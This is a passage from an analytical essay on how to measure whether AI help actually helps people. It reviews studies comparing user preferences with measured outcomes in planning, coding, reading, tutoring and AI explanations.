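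SUMMAC involved the same choice. Analysts took 20 seconds per decision with the shortest summaries and 59 with full articles, but they made better decisions with the full articles. Which is better depends on how valuable an analyst's time is and how much harm comes from missing a document. The choice of task also matters. The program from Carnegie Group and Carnegie Mellon University had the highest F-score in the relevance task but tied for the lowest when analysts sorted documents into categories, though the differences in the second task could have been due to chance.

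Even the ground truth may rest on opinion. SUMMAC scored analysts against other people's judgments of what was relevant. When 14 analysts read the same full articles, pairs of them agreed about 69% of the time on average, and all 14 agreed on only 17% of the decisions.

Defenders of outcome tests can reply that these choices are visible. Anyone who dislikes the 3-to-1 ratio can recalculate the result with another figure, whereas a rater weighs speed against accuracy in her head and reports only her conclusion. That is an advantage, but it doesn't tell a developer which figure to use. Kulveit and colleagues propose weighting measures differently for different kinds of work, but someone still has to set the weights.

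Many kinds of help, like the condolence letter, come with no task to score. Hullman and colleagues limit their framework to decisions that an experimenter can score the same way for everyone, which rules out studies of emotional responses. Advice about whether to leave a job does lead to a decision, but the results may take years to appear, and two people who make the same choice may want different things from it.

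Explanations raise a subtler difficulty. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people need explanations mostly when they can't fully specify what they want from an AI system. A bank may want its loan system to be fair without being able to write down everything that fairness requires. With a complete definition, it could check the system directly and would have less need for explanations. An experimenter can count how many unfair decisions people spot with an explanation, but only if someone has already worked out which decisions are unfair.

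## Whether people prefer the help that helps them

If people reliably preferred the help that serves them best, developers could collect votes and skip outcome tests, which cost far more. To check whether they do, experimenters have to collect both votes and test results from the same people about the same help, and few have done so. The most detailed attempt is the experiment that included the basketball problem.

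### The Planorama experiment

Balepur and colleagues ran the experiment on Planorama, a website they built, and published the results in September 2025. They gathered 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that require several facts, keeping only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 405B) wrote 600 plans, two for each question. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal the answer or any intermediate result, so a plan could only guide the person's own work.

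Participants saw a question with both plans and picked the one they thought would help them solve it more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. They then followed one of the plans, assigned at random regardless of their pick. The steps appeared one at a time, next to a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia, and participants had three minutes. 126 people made 5,584 comparisons and followed plans 4,388 times.

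The experimenters recorded whether each person's first answer was right and how long the person took. Nobody could try both plans for the same question, so one plan might look better only because stronger solvers happened to get it. To correct for this, the team used item response theory, a method from exam design. It gives each person a skill score θ and each combination of question and plan a difficulty score β. The chance of a right answer is then

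P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where γ sets how sharply the chance rises with skill. This is the same curve that Arena uses to turn votes into scores, except that a person now plays against a question instead of one model against another. A second equation links skill and difficulty to solving time. It uses only right answers, because someone who fails slowly may be confused or may just be trying hard. For each question, the plan with the lower difficulty score counts as the more helpful one.

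The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Tossing a coin would score 50%. The team tried other ways to predict the more helpful plan, and none reached 63%:

| Way of picking the more helpful plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's votes | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgment | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
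| A GPT-4o agent's own results with the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

For 129 of the 300 questions, most people preferred the less helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues read all of these cases, and some of the mistakes would have been hard to avoid. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who followed it got the answer. To predict this, a voter would have had to know how the search tool handled such queries.

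In other cases, the wording seems to have misled people. Two plans for a question about the film director Andrew Stanton were nearly the same, but one told people to find his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit." People preferred the second, but five of those who followed it typed the phrase into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which didn't help. In one maths problem, every voter preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct one that ended with a needless instruction to round the result.

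The team also checked whether simple features of the text could predict people's votes. People preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated more of the question's words. None of the measured features predicted which maths plan worked better. In trivia, shorter plans helped, but repeating the question's words was not reliably linked to success. Together, the features explained 12% of the variation in votes for maths and none of the variation in helpfulness. For trivia, the figures were 14% and 5%.

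### How much of the mismatch is noise

All of these figures take the measured winner in each pair to be the plan that really helps more. But 4,388 runs spread over 600 plans is only about seven runs per plan. Suppose people get about 70% of the questions right. The standard error of the difference between two plans, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 7.3) ≈ 0.24

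or 24 percentage points. If one plan truly raises accuracy by 10 points, the other will still come out ahead about a third of the time. Somebody who always knew the better plan would therefore match the measured winner only 66% of the time, which makes a score of 63% look much less like failure.

How badly people chose depends on how much the plans in a pair really differ, which is unknown. Overall, people's votes matched the measured winner on 54% of the questions. The last column below shows how often people would have to pick the truly better plan to produce that 54%, when plans are compared on accuracy alone.

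| True difference between the plans | Match for a perfect judge | How often people truly chose well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 58% | 73% |
| 10 points | 66% | 62% |
| 20 points | 80% | 56% |
| 30 points | 89% | 55% |

A result of 54% means people are close to guessing if the plans differ a lot, but fairly good judges might get the same result if the plans differ only a little. The 54% is also uncertain by about 6 points either way, since it comes from 300 questions. If the true difference between the plans is 10 points, the result is consistent both with people choosing no better than chance and with people choosing the better plan nearly 80% of the time.

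Solving times add information because they can differ between two people who both got the answer right, but they are noisy too. Suppose people's times with the same plan typically vary by a factor of about 1.6, and five of the seven runs end in a right answer. A plan that truly cuts solving time by 20% would then come out faster about three times in four. The item response model also helps by adjusting for which people happened to get which plan, but it can't adjust for a slip in arithmetic or a lucky search. When the team repeated the analysis using accuracy alone or time alone, votes still predicted the winner poorly. Those checks reuse the same few runs per plan, so they don't show whether there were too few.

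Two other results in the paper are weaker evidence than they appear. The team estimated the item response model five times from separate starting points and got the same winner for every pair each time. This shows that the estimates were stable for this data, but a new group of participants might still have produced different winners. The team also split each pair into the plan with the better average result and the plan with the worse one, and took the clear gap between the two groups as evidence that the plans really differed. But with seven runs per plan, sorting by results would produce an average gap of about 19 points even if the two plans in each pair were equally good.

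Another of the team's tests avoids this problem. Plans were assigned at random, so some people followed the plan they had picked and others followed the one they had rejected. Comparing these groups doesn't require knowing which plan is better, and it pools many runs instead of seven. The two groups had about the same accuracy and speed. This also counts against the idea that each person knows what suits them and only the majority gets it wrong.

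About two thirds of the participants made comparisons before following a plan. If they also did about two thirds of the runs, the margin of error on accuracy is roughly 5 points in each subject. So getting their preferred plan probably did not raise people's accuracy by as much as 10 points. The test cannot show why. If two plans truly differ by 10 points and people choose the better one 62% of the time, those who get their choice will do only 2.4 points better than those who don't, a gain too small for the experiment to detect.

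Planorama therefore gives good evidence that letting people choose between two plausible plans from the same model gained them little, but weaker evidence that people are bad judges of plans. It also gives little evidence about choices between good help and plainly bad help. The experimenters included some pairs with one obviously incorrect plan to check attention, and they dropped only seven people for failing the study's various checks.

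### Programmers and vocabulary learners

Mozannar and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about programmers in 2024. Their participants took an average of 400 seconds per task without AI. The results for the three models that they assigned at random were:

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
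| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b, the larger of two coding models from Meta, saved people almost as much time as GPT-3.5, yet they accepted its suggestions least often and rated it lowest. Some of their complaints were about real faults. Its chat replies took about 10 seconds, compared with 5 for the other models, which annoyed people but didn't measurably slow their work. Many people also wrote that its autocomplete suggestions ignored the rest of their code.

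Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. Among these three models, though, GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the conclusion depends on the order of the two CodeLlama models. Each version of a model had only 25 to 35 users, and the difference in acceptance between the CodeLlama models could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger. With chat, people using the larger CodeLlama model finished tasks 23% faster than people using the smaller one (confidence interval 3% to 39%).

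The team added GPT-4o later in 2024, so its users were not randomly assigned. They gave it the highest rating, 6.9, but saved only 60 seconds per task, no more than GPT-3.5's users did. No model led people to finish significantly more tasks in the 35 minutes.

One sign of preference did match how much the models helped. The experimenters checked whether accepted suggestions were still in people's code up to a minute later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and the same two models also saved more time. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to get a proper look at it, so keeping it reflects a better-informed judgment than accepting it does. This supports collecting ratings after people have used the help.

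Before Planorama, Balepur and other researchers worked on memory aids for vocabulary. A typical aid links "benevolent" to the similar-sounding "benefit," then explains that a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), 45 students learned difficult English words on a flashcard app, and a specially trained version of Llama 2 70B wrote two aids for each word. A student who got a word wrong saw one of its aids, rated it out of five, and saw the word again later. A student who got the word right saw both aids and picked the one that seemed better for learning. The researchers counted an aid as more effective if students who studied with it needed fewer attempts to learn the word.

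Students picked the more effective aid in only 41% of 59 pairs. The aid with the higher average rating was more effective in 51% of 73 pairs. A student's rating of an aid had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how many attempts that student then needed.

These numbers are even noisier than Planorama's. The pairs averaged fewer than four labels each, so a single student could often decide which aid counted as more effective. Chance would produce a match rate of 41% or lower about one time in ten, so there is no good evidence that students favored the worse aid. The correlation also mixes hard words with easy ones and quick learners with slow ones, which would hide some of any real insight students had. But the study does show that the way of asking matters, because students' picks and ratings favored the same aid in only 68% of the pairs where both produced a winner.

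### Developers who believed AI had sped them up

A person who can't tell which of two kinds of help is better can still know whether they are being helped at all. Becker and colleagues tested this second ability in a trial with experienced developers from February to June 2025. The developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the figure | AI's effect on time per task |
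|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving developers believed they had seen.

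The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. They misjudged only the difference that AI made, probably because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

The developers also logged the measured times themselves, but reporting how long a finished task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. The coin flip made the two sets of tasks comparable. The researchers also studied screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing what it wrote. They were also idle slightly more often.

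Some of the developers told the researchers that working with AI took less effort. Someone who values that could sensibly choose the AI even if she knew it was slower. Her preference could therefore be sound even when she is wrong about the speed, and a simple rating of the tool would mix the two.

AI tools have improved a great deal since that trial. In the follow-up whose data METR distrusts, newly recruited developers took 4% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 15% less to 9% more. METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided asking anyone to work without AI. Participants got either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 at random and had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight.

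It is harder to say whether people still overestimate their gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI. METR suspects that some answers are too high. Seven people gave at least two answers claiming that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR knows of no study besides that trial that has compared workers' beliefs about AI's effect on their productivity with its measured effect on the same people, so the direct evidence for this illusion comes from 16 developers using the tools of early 2025.

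### Length, polish and style control

Ratings can also go wrong because an answer's style sways people. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Balepur and colleagues cite 2024 research by Hosking and others to make a similar point, that polish can hide flaws.

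Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss 120b explain why a streaming service had suggested a film, then asked 216 people to rate the explanations. People gave higher ratings to longer explanations (a correlation of 0.46) and to ones that were harder to read. So did fourteen AI models that rated the explanations.

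The lowest-rated explanations averaged 3.1 out of 5. They were about one sentence long, and the model had written them from the actual chain of reasoning behind the recommendation. The highest-rated kind averaged 3.6, although the model had been given no information about the viewer's tastes or how the recommender worked, and so had to make something up. The top four kinds had similar ratings, so their order means little, but people clearly rated a plausible invention above a short account based on the real reason. The films came from an existing dataset of recommendations to other people, so participants could not check the explanations against their own tastes as a real viewer might. Wardatzky and colleagues also did not test whether any explanation helped people choose a film.

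People in this study favored long texts, while people in Planorama favored short ones. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone about to carry out a plan has to work through every step, but someone who only has to rate an explanation can enjoy the detail without having to act on it. If so, developers can't measure length bias once and apply the same correction to every task.

The usual reply is that leaderboards can adjust for style, as Arena has done since August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once the adjustment took length and formatting into account. In simplified form, the adjustment adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

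P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − c·d))

Here *a* and *b* are the models' scores as before, *d* is how much longer A's answer is, and *c* is how strongly voters favor length. The computer estimates *c* and the scores together from the votes, which is possible because the difference in length between the two models' answers varies from request to request. If A tends to win when its answer is longer and lose when it is shorter, the estimate of *c* goes up.

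Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and A's answers are always 200 words longer. If an extra 200 words multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5 across the site, adjusting for length will cancel A's lead and rank the two models as equal. This is right if the extra words are padding, because A can no longer gain by adding more. But if those words contain a step that recipients need, the adjustment penalises A for being more helpful. The votes could be identical in both cases, so we can't determine from the votes alone whether the extra words are padding or useful.

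The same difficulty affects the estimate of *c*. A model may write more on the requests it understands best, so voters may be rewarding the better answer instead of the length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds. It acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better ones. An experiment could separate the effect of length from that of quality by padding some answers at random without changing their content. An outcome test would still be needed to learn whether the padding helped or hindered the people who used the answers.

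Users value more than style. In a draft paper, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain from better models, and 71% for coding. This is a reason to think preferences carry real information about quality. But the gain is an estimate of how much people value the models, so it can't show whether the answers they like best are the ones that help them most.

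An adjustment can also correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure. Adjusting for the number of words and headings would not have taken away the season-totals plan's votes, because people seem to have liked its method. Someone had to watch them use the method to find out that it caused them trouble.

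## Reading and learning tests taken after the help

A test taken after the help measures what people learned from it only if the questions are good. People may already know the material, find the answer to one question in the wording of another, or secretly ask an AI. Any of these raises their scores even if they learned nothing from the help.

### How to build one

People should need the text to answer a reading question. The surest check is to try the question on people who have not read the text, as Pfafflin did with the machine translations. If they do as well as readers do, the question tests general knowledge, and the test writers should replace it.

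One question can also reveal the answer to another. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes four trial runs of an experiment that ended with a quiz for programmers. In one run, screen recordings showed people scrolling between questions to work out the answers, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. They also checked that people who did well on each question tended to do well on the whole quiz, because a question that strong and weak programmers answer equally well only adds noise.

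A bigger problem was keeping AI away from the group that had to work without it. In the first trial run, 35% of that group used AI, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% did. The researchers then recruited through a different company and checked screen recordings. Such cheating makes the two groups more alike, so it can hide both harm and benefit from AI help.

The experimenter also has to decide whether readers may look back at the text during the test. A test taken without the text measures memory as well as understanding, but readers who can look back may skip the reading and just search for the answers, especially when the text is long.

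A tutoring study usually needs a score from before the help too. Students may remember questions they have already seen, so researchers prepare two forms of the test that cover the same topics at about the same difficulty. The forms never match perfectly, and if the second is two questions harder, every student's gain will look two questions smaller than it was. Giving half the students the harder form first cancels this out. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *StudentBench*, which compared AI tutors with human ones.

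The groups may also start from different levels. Suppose 20 students take a 20-question test, a draw gives ten of them an AI tutor, and all 20 then take the second form. With invented numbers:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 10 | 14 |
| No tutor | 12 | 15 |

The tutored group scored 1 question lower than the comparison group on the final test but improved by 1 question more. Final scores understate the tutor's effect, because random assignment happened to give it weaker students. But some students scored low on the first test only because they had a bad day, and they would have caught up without help, so comparing gains overstates the effect.

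The usual solution is to estimate from the data how much of an early lead lasts. Suppose that, within each group, students who start 1 question ahead finish 0.6 questions ahead on average. The tutored group started 2 questions behind, so one would expect it to finish 1.2 behind if the tutor did nothing:

adjusted uplift = (14 − 15) − 0.6 × (10 − 12) = 0.2

It finished only 1 behind, so the best estimate is that the tutor added a fifth of a question. Statisticians call this method analysis of covariance.

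### Google's test of simplified texts

In May 2025, Google researchers published a reading test far larger than earlier ones of its kind in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 31 passages in simpler language while trying to keep all the information. The passages covered six subjects and ranged from biomedical papers to legal documents about housing.

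The team recruited 4,563 people and excluded anyone with a background in the subject they would read about. Each person read several passages on one subject and answered two five-option questions about each. The team randomly assigned people to see the original text, the simplified text or both, and also randomized whether they could look back at the text while answering. The question writers had not seen the simplified versions, so they couldn't favor the new wording.

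People who could look back at the text got 44.3% of the questions right with the original version and 48.2% with the simplified one, a gain of 3.9 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). When people could not look back, scores were up to 9 points lower for both versions, but the gain from simplifying was still about 4 points.

The gain varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Gain with the simplified text (points) |
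|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |
| All six subjects | 3.9 |

The other two subjects were biology and literature. Since the average gain over all six is only 3.9 points, scores on those two can't have risen on average, and they probably fell by a point or two. Without the biomedical papers, the overall gain would be about 2 points.

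The biggest improvement on any question was 38 points. The question asked what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines lung scarring with emphysema. In the original passage, the answer came at the end of a long sentence about "obstructive and restrictive changes." The simplified version ended with a short sentence explaining that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly.

People also rated the simplified texts 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale and were 0.24 points more confident in their answers. But their confidence rose significantly even in biology and literature, where their answers do not seem to have improved. A developer who relied on readers' confidence would have counted those texts as successes too. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. Still, understanding a text equally well with less effort is a benefit.

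The study had no group that answered without reading a text, so it is hard to judge how large a gain of 3.9 points is. If people without the text would have scored 20%, the rate expected from guessing, the original texts added 24.3 points and the simplified ones 28.2, so simplification increased the gain from reading by about a sixth. If general knowledge would have raised their score to 35%, the increase was over 40%. The participants were also paid survey-takers with a reason to hurry. Someone reading about her own diagnosis might gain less from simplification because she would work harder at the original, or gain more because she would read both versions carefully.

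### Help that takes over the practice

Unlike a simplified text, which the student still has to read, a chatbot can do a student's exercises for them. The experiment in Turkish high schools is the best-known evidence that this can lower later scores. Bastani and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and their earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

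About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practiced and took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. All students in a class got the same kind of help, and the researchers adjusted the results for each student's grades from the previous year.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
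|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base (plain chat) | 14 points higher | 5.4 points lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints only) | 36 points higher | 0.4 points lower |

The widely quoted 17% drop for GPT Base is therefore about 5 points out of 100, and the standard error allows for a drop of 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor's result is close to zero, but a gain of 2 points or a loss of 3 would also fit the data.

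GPT Tutor held back full solutions, but it also had the correct answers and a list of common mistakes from teachers. So GPT Base may have harmed students by doing their work for them or by teaching them wrong methods. To find out which, the researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It answered correctly only 51% of the time.

On problems where GPT Base made more errors of logic, its users did worse in practice. If they had learned the wrong method, they would be expected to do worse on the matching exam problems too, but they did not do significantly worse. This suggests that they were copying answers, as does the students' most common message, which asked for the answer. Students in the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less than the others. GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better on the exam, though they hadn't.

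The same pattern appears outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform and reports that, after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It compares problems by how easily AI could solve them, and students by how much supervision they had. These comparisons are weaker evidence about cause than a randomised experiment, but the data cover nearly three years of ordinary study.

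Adults at work may face the same trade-off. Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, mostly junior, complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

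The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The researchers watched the recordings and sorted AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
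| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |

The 86% comes from only two people. Everyone chose their own way of working, so people who ask for explanations may simply be better at learning. The bottom three groups, which used AI most thoughtfully, averaged 69% overall, about the same as people without AI, so even they didn't clearly learn more than they would have without it.

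In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber." The AI group was no slower. It did learn less about one library, during a task that took about half an hour and came with instructions to finish as fast as possible.

### Help that raised later scores

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a Google language model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. The pupils used a maths website run by Eedi. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the site chose at random whether to offer a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it.

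| Help | Right on the same question, second try | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second column is the better test of learning, because a pupil can get the same question right just by remembering what the tutor told her. LearnLM's lead over written hints shrank from 28 points to 10 on the next topic, but a 10-point lead is still very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over human tutors was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the chance that LearnLM was better than human tutors at 93.6%, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

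The trial compared a tutor who had an AI with a tutor who didn't, so it can't show how well LearnLM teaches alone. Tutors changed about a quarter of its messages, most often to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had lost patience. Without the tutors, some pupils might have given up.

The test gains that Contractor and Reyes found, immediately and a week later, came from ordinary ChatGPT, with no special instructions and nobody checking its messages. Students allowed to use it also wrote slightly better essays without AI a week later. Neither the test gain nor the essay gain at one week quite reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

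Students in the AI group were more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains around a fifth of the immediate gain. They found no cheating a week later.

Students' ratings of their own knowledge did not reflect their test scores in this experiment either. Those allowed to use AI scored higher but rated their knowledge about the same as the others did. They judged the tool's effect more accurately, guessing that AI had raised their score on the later test by 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points.

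### What separates harm from benefit

AI does not generally reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect in two laboratory experiments.

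A lack of guardrails may explain the harmful cases. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of earlier research, warns that general-purpose chatbots can weaken critical thinking when students use them without guardrails. Guardrails can help, but they aren't always necessary for learning, since the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment also had plain ChatGPT and learned more.

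A better explanation is whether people still do the thinking that the test will require. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most AI users worked with ChatGPT, mainly by asking it to explain things, but about 9% (roughly six students) only had it do the work. These students' essays got much higher marks than those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. This result proves little on its own because the group was so small and the students chose to work this way.

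Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six in which everyone had the same AI but some learners were required or encouraged to do more of the thinking. The methods included written advice, a requirement to take notes and tutors that withhold answers. Later test scores rose in four of the six. In one of the other two, advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't improve. Getting people to stop copying may not be enough if they don't replace it with something useful.

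Incentives probably also matter. In Turkey, practice scores counted towards students' grades, so students could raise their grades by copying answers. Shen and Tamkin paid people a flat fee and told them to work fast. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays. Their students also had a fixed 35 minutes with little else to do, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading. At home, they might have used the saved time for something else. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

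### Is it fair to take the tool away?

A test without AI takes away a tool that people will usually have. Nobody judges an accountant by how well she works without a spreadsheet, and a programmer who forgets how Trio works can ask an AI again tomorrow. AI may also let people do things they could never do alone, which a test without it would not measure. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% of the answers described work that had been beyond the developers' reach before AI. On this view, a fair test would let everyone use the tool and score the work they produce.

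The objection is right about some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors. Bastani and colleagues accept that calculators reduced the need for arithmetic, but they argue that ChatGPT replaces a much wider range of intellectual skills and is often wrong. Students who copied from GPT Base copied a wrong answer about half the time, whereas nobody has to check a calculator. The students should have been able to spot its mistakes in simple arithmetic, yet these lowered their practice scores about as much as its logical errors did.

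That error rate is from the GPT-4 of 2023. Newer models rarely get school maths wrong, so the comparison with a calculator is now stronger for that kind of problem. The reply works better for difficult professional tasks, where AI still makes mistakes and a person is responsible for catching them. Shen and Tamkin therefore chose quiz questions that tested the skills people need to check an AI's code, which are reading it, finding errors in it and understanding the concepts behind it.

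People may also need basic skills to use AI well, as Hamsa Bastani argued in an interview quoted by Knowledge at Wharton. But neither experiment showed that people who had learned less later used AI worse or missed more of its mistakes. In real work, a programmer could ask a second AI to check the code, which might make up for what she hadn't learned.

Unaided tests can also reveal differences that don't show in finished work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that does not enforce limits on AI. Yao checked which of them had qualified for two major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that qualifying rounds favor people who use AI to practice better over people who use it instead of practicing, even though both may submit equally good work on Codeforces.

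Letting everyone use the tool would answer the objection, but it could hide the skill that its critics worry about. Suppose an AI gets 95% of tasks right, and one person catches 60% of its mistakes while another catches 20%. With the AI, the first person gets 98% of tasks right and the second gets 96%. A short test would probably miss that gap, although the second person lets through twice as many errors. An experimenter could measure the difference more directly by deliberately putting mistakes into the AI's answers. If half the answers were wrong, the first person would get 80% right and the second 60%.

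## Whether AI explanations improve people's decisions

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people tell an AI's wrong answers from its right ones. To test this, experimenters usually divide people into three groups. One group makes a series of decisions alone, another sees an AI's advice on each decision, and the third sees the same advice with an explanation. The experimenters score every decision against the ground truth, and the difference in scores between the last two groups is the uplift from the explanation.

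A single score can hide both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). An explanation can reduce one and increase the other.

Suppose an AI advises on decisions with two options and is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 85% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. Over 100 decisions:

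| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| With explanations | 72 | 12 | 8 | 80 |

People accept the advice 76 times without explanations and 84 times with them, but they are right 80 times either way. The explanations prevent four cases of under-reliance and cause four of over-reliance. A developer who counted only acceptances would wrongly conclude that the explanations had improved people's decisions.

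With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so

change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

where p is the share of the AI's advice that is right. Here that is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, the explanations would raise their accuracy by almost 4 points. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, the explanations would lower it by 5. An explanation that does little except make people agree more can therefore look useful if the experimenter picks a good enough AI.

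### When people and the AI are about equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in the studies that had reported benefits from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one of them, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 51% right alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone got 87%, so they would have done best by copying its answers.

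Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their AI was based on RoBERTa, a language model far weaker than today's. In two tasks, people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of them. In the third task, people answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the AI scored 65%. The team recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. For the reviews, it paid people for each right answer, plus a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

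Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that one of the researchers had adapted from a preparation book or written in the same style.

On beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the influential words were also highlighted. People with AI advice were more accurate than both unaided people and the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly raise accuracy on any of them. With 100 people in each group, explanations are unlikely to have raised accuracy on the beer reviews by more than about one percentage point.

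On the beer reviews and the LSAT, as in the worked example, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious and they had learned to be wary.

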